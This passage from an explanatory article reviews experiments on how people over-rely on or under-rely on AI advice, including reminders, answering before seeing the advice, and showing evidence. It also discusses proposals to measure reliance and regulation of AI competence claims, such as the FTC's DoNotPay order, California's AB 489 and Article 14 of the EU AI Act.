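| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
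| Answer only implied | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced how often people accepted wrong advice. People given either one also rejected more right advice, although those increases were not statistically significant. Only the reminder seemed to reduce both the acceptance of wrong advice and the rejection of right advice. It was also the only measure that significantly improved the ratio of right advice accepted to wrong advice accepted, which Bo and colleagues use to judge how appropriately people rely on the AI. But this was one significant result (p = 0.04) among twelve comparisons of that ratio across the two tasks, so it could easily be due to chance.

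None of the measures significantly changed how many logic questions people got right. One reason may be that 64% of first answers were wrong, so people who accepted wrong advice often replaced one wrong answer with another.

Whether these measures help also depends on how often the AI is right. If the percentages in the table stayed the same with a better system, highlighting would cause more mistakes than it prevented once the AI was right in more than about 56% of disagreements. For implied answers, the threshold would be about 70%. A warning designed for a weak model could therefore do harm if the developer kept it for a stronger one.

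The trade-off was clearer in the task with jars of beans. When the advice only implied a number and participants had to finish the calculation themselves, the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who ignored helpful advice rose from 9% to 33%. The reminder had no clear benefit on this task.

Participants also judged their own decisions poorly. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the AI than after they made the right one. Each participant saw only four pieces of advice, so the experiment could not show whether people would learn to ignore a reminder that appeared under every answer, as Bo and colleagues warn they might.

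### Answering before seeing the advice

Making users commit to an answer first should give them something to compare the advice with. In the skin-diagnosis experiment by Orson Xu and colleagues, physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. This suggests that the order matters, but it doesn't show whether answering first mainly prevents deference to wrong advice or to correct advice. The experiment by Bo and colleagues doesn't show this either, because all the groups answered first. More than half of those who saw unchanged advice on the logic questions still gave in when it was wrong, so answering first is not enough on its own.

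*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced players in a trivia tournament. Teams agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI systems, with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer. Teams gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7% of cases, and missed a chance to correct a wrong answer in 3.9%. Everyone answered before seeing the suggestions here too, so the low rates may be due to the players' knowledge or the discussion within teams rather than to answering first.

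Answering first may also have had a drawback in the tournament. When a team's wrong answer matched that of one AI system and the other system was right, the team rejected the right answer 64.5% of the time. Agreement with one system seems to have reassured players who were already committed to their answer. Highly skilled teams were particularly prone to this mistake.

In another part of the game, AI teammates could answer without asking, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could switch an AI off for the rest of the game, and eight of the nine teams scored better than they would have by leaving their AIs on, but they made 73% of these decisions later than they should have. Being able to switch an advisor off is useful, but people may do so only after it has made several damaging mistakes.

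To test whether answering first improves decisions, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to answer before or after seeing the same advice, then count how often they follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

### Showing the evidence instead of explaining it

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI fact-checker. For each of eight claims, such as one that windmills never repay the energy it takes to build them, participants saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two documents it had used. They then chose to use the verdict or do more research. The verdict was wrong on half the claims.

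One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got no explanation.

| Participants saw | Wrong verdict used | Right verdict not used |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 36% | 27% |
| Evidence and reasons for the verdict | 39% | 24% |
| Evidence and reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 32% | 29% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. If they are real, the explanations mostly changed how willing people were to trust the AI, since each gain in one column came with a loss in the other.

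Participants read far more of the evidence than people usually do when they have to follow a link. Across the three groups, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Participants in the new experiment could read the documents in the same window and had little else to do. Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading, because 83% of the group without one opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups that had one.

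The experiment does not show how much the evidence itself helped, because every participant had access to it. Participants could also reject a verdict without consequence, whereas a patient who decides to do more research may have to wait weeks for an appointment. People can also read evidence without being able to judge it. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was credible. A chatbot could therefore seem more credible by quoting figures that looked precise.

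### Measuring overreliance before and after release

These experiments measured overreliance by giving people advice the researchers knew was right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues, whose team included members of OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, want developers to make such measurement central to how they build and deploy language models. They argue that the usual methods suit chatbots poorly, because a user may influence the answer over a long conversation, accept only part of it, or ask for advice about a relationship, where nobody can say what the correct answer is.

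They recommend recording how much of an answer people use, which sources they open, what they ask next and how confident they become. They also suggest judging reliance by its outcome, so that a user overrelies if she relies on the model and does not get what she wanted. That would make it possible to study advice on questions with no correct answer, but it would not distinguish bad advice from bad luck. A patient who follows excellent advice to have an operation, and is among the 2% whom it harms, would wrongly be counted as overrelying.

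The proposal by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests different tests before and after release, though it does not set out a schedule for them. Before releasing each new version, a developer could give several hundred people a mix of right and wrong answers from the model and count how often they accept wrong answers or reject right ones, as Bo and colleagues did. After release, the developer could see how often people open sources or ask follow-up questions, but not whether they were right to accept an answer. To learn that, it would need to have experts check a random sample of answers and then ask the users who received them what they did.

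Critics may reply that nobody has shown overreliance to be common, or that it will matter less as models improve. Ibrahim and colleagues answer that good measurements are lacking and that the errors of better models are harder to notice. These are reasons to measure overreliance, but not to assume it is widespread. People also lose more by ignoring good advice as models improve, so developers should measure underreliance just as carefully.

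In October 2025, OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It also estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Together, the tests and the estimate cover one of the risks that Ibrahim and colleagues describe, both before and after release, but neither measures how often people believe a wrong answer about their medicines. Developers do not seem to publish that figure routinely.

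### Rules on claims of competence

Governments can also penalise companies for false claims of competence. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission filed a complaint against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", alleging that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The final order, issued in 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence.

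The order binds only DoNotPay, though other companies that exaggerate what their products can do risk similar action. In the surveyors' formula, the order raises the penalty for sounding sure without good reason. Whether that deters an incompetent advisor depends on how likely the FTC is to notice and whether the penalty exceeds what the company earns from the claim.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers and deployers of AI systems from using terms or phrases, in advertising or in the system itself, that imply a licensed human health professional is providing the advice. Each use counts as a separate violation, and the state's licensing boards can enforce the law. This removes one false sign of competence, but a chatbot that claims no licence can still sound like a doctor. The experiments on length and explanations suggest that many people would find it convincing.

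Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to disregard or override the system's output and to remain aware of *automation bias*, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on that output. The article protects people through a trained overseer, but a patient who asks an ordinary chatbot about her symptoms will often have none.

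These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how any of these three rules has affected users' trust, and the effect of Article 14 in operation cannot yet be measured. Some of the experiments suggest that awareness may not be enough to prevent overtrust. Alysandratos and colleagues told people exactly how a charlatan chose its answers, and most still preferred it to the expert. Bo and colleagues tested a reminder, which is closer to the approach in Article 14. When wrong advice contradicted their own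 answer to a logic question, people who saw the reminder still accepted the advice 44% of the time. Regulators could ask providers to measure how often overseers accept wrong output and reject correct output, since an overseer who is fully aware of automation bias can still make both mistakes.
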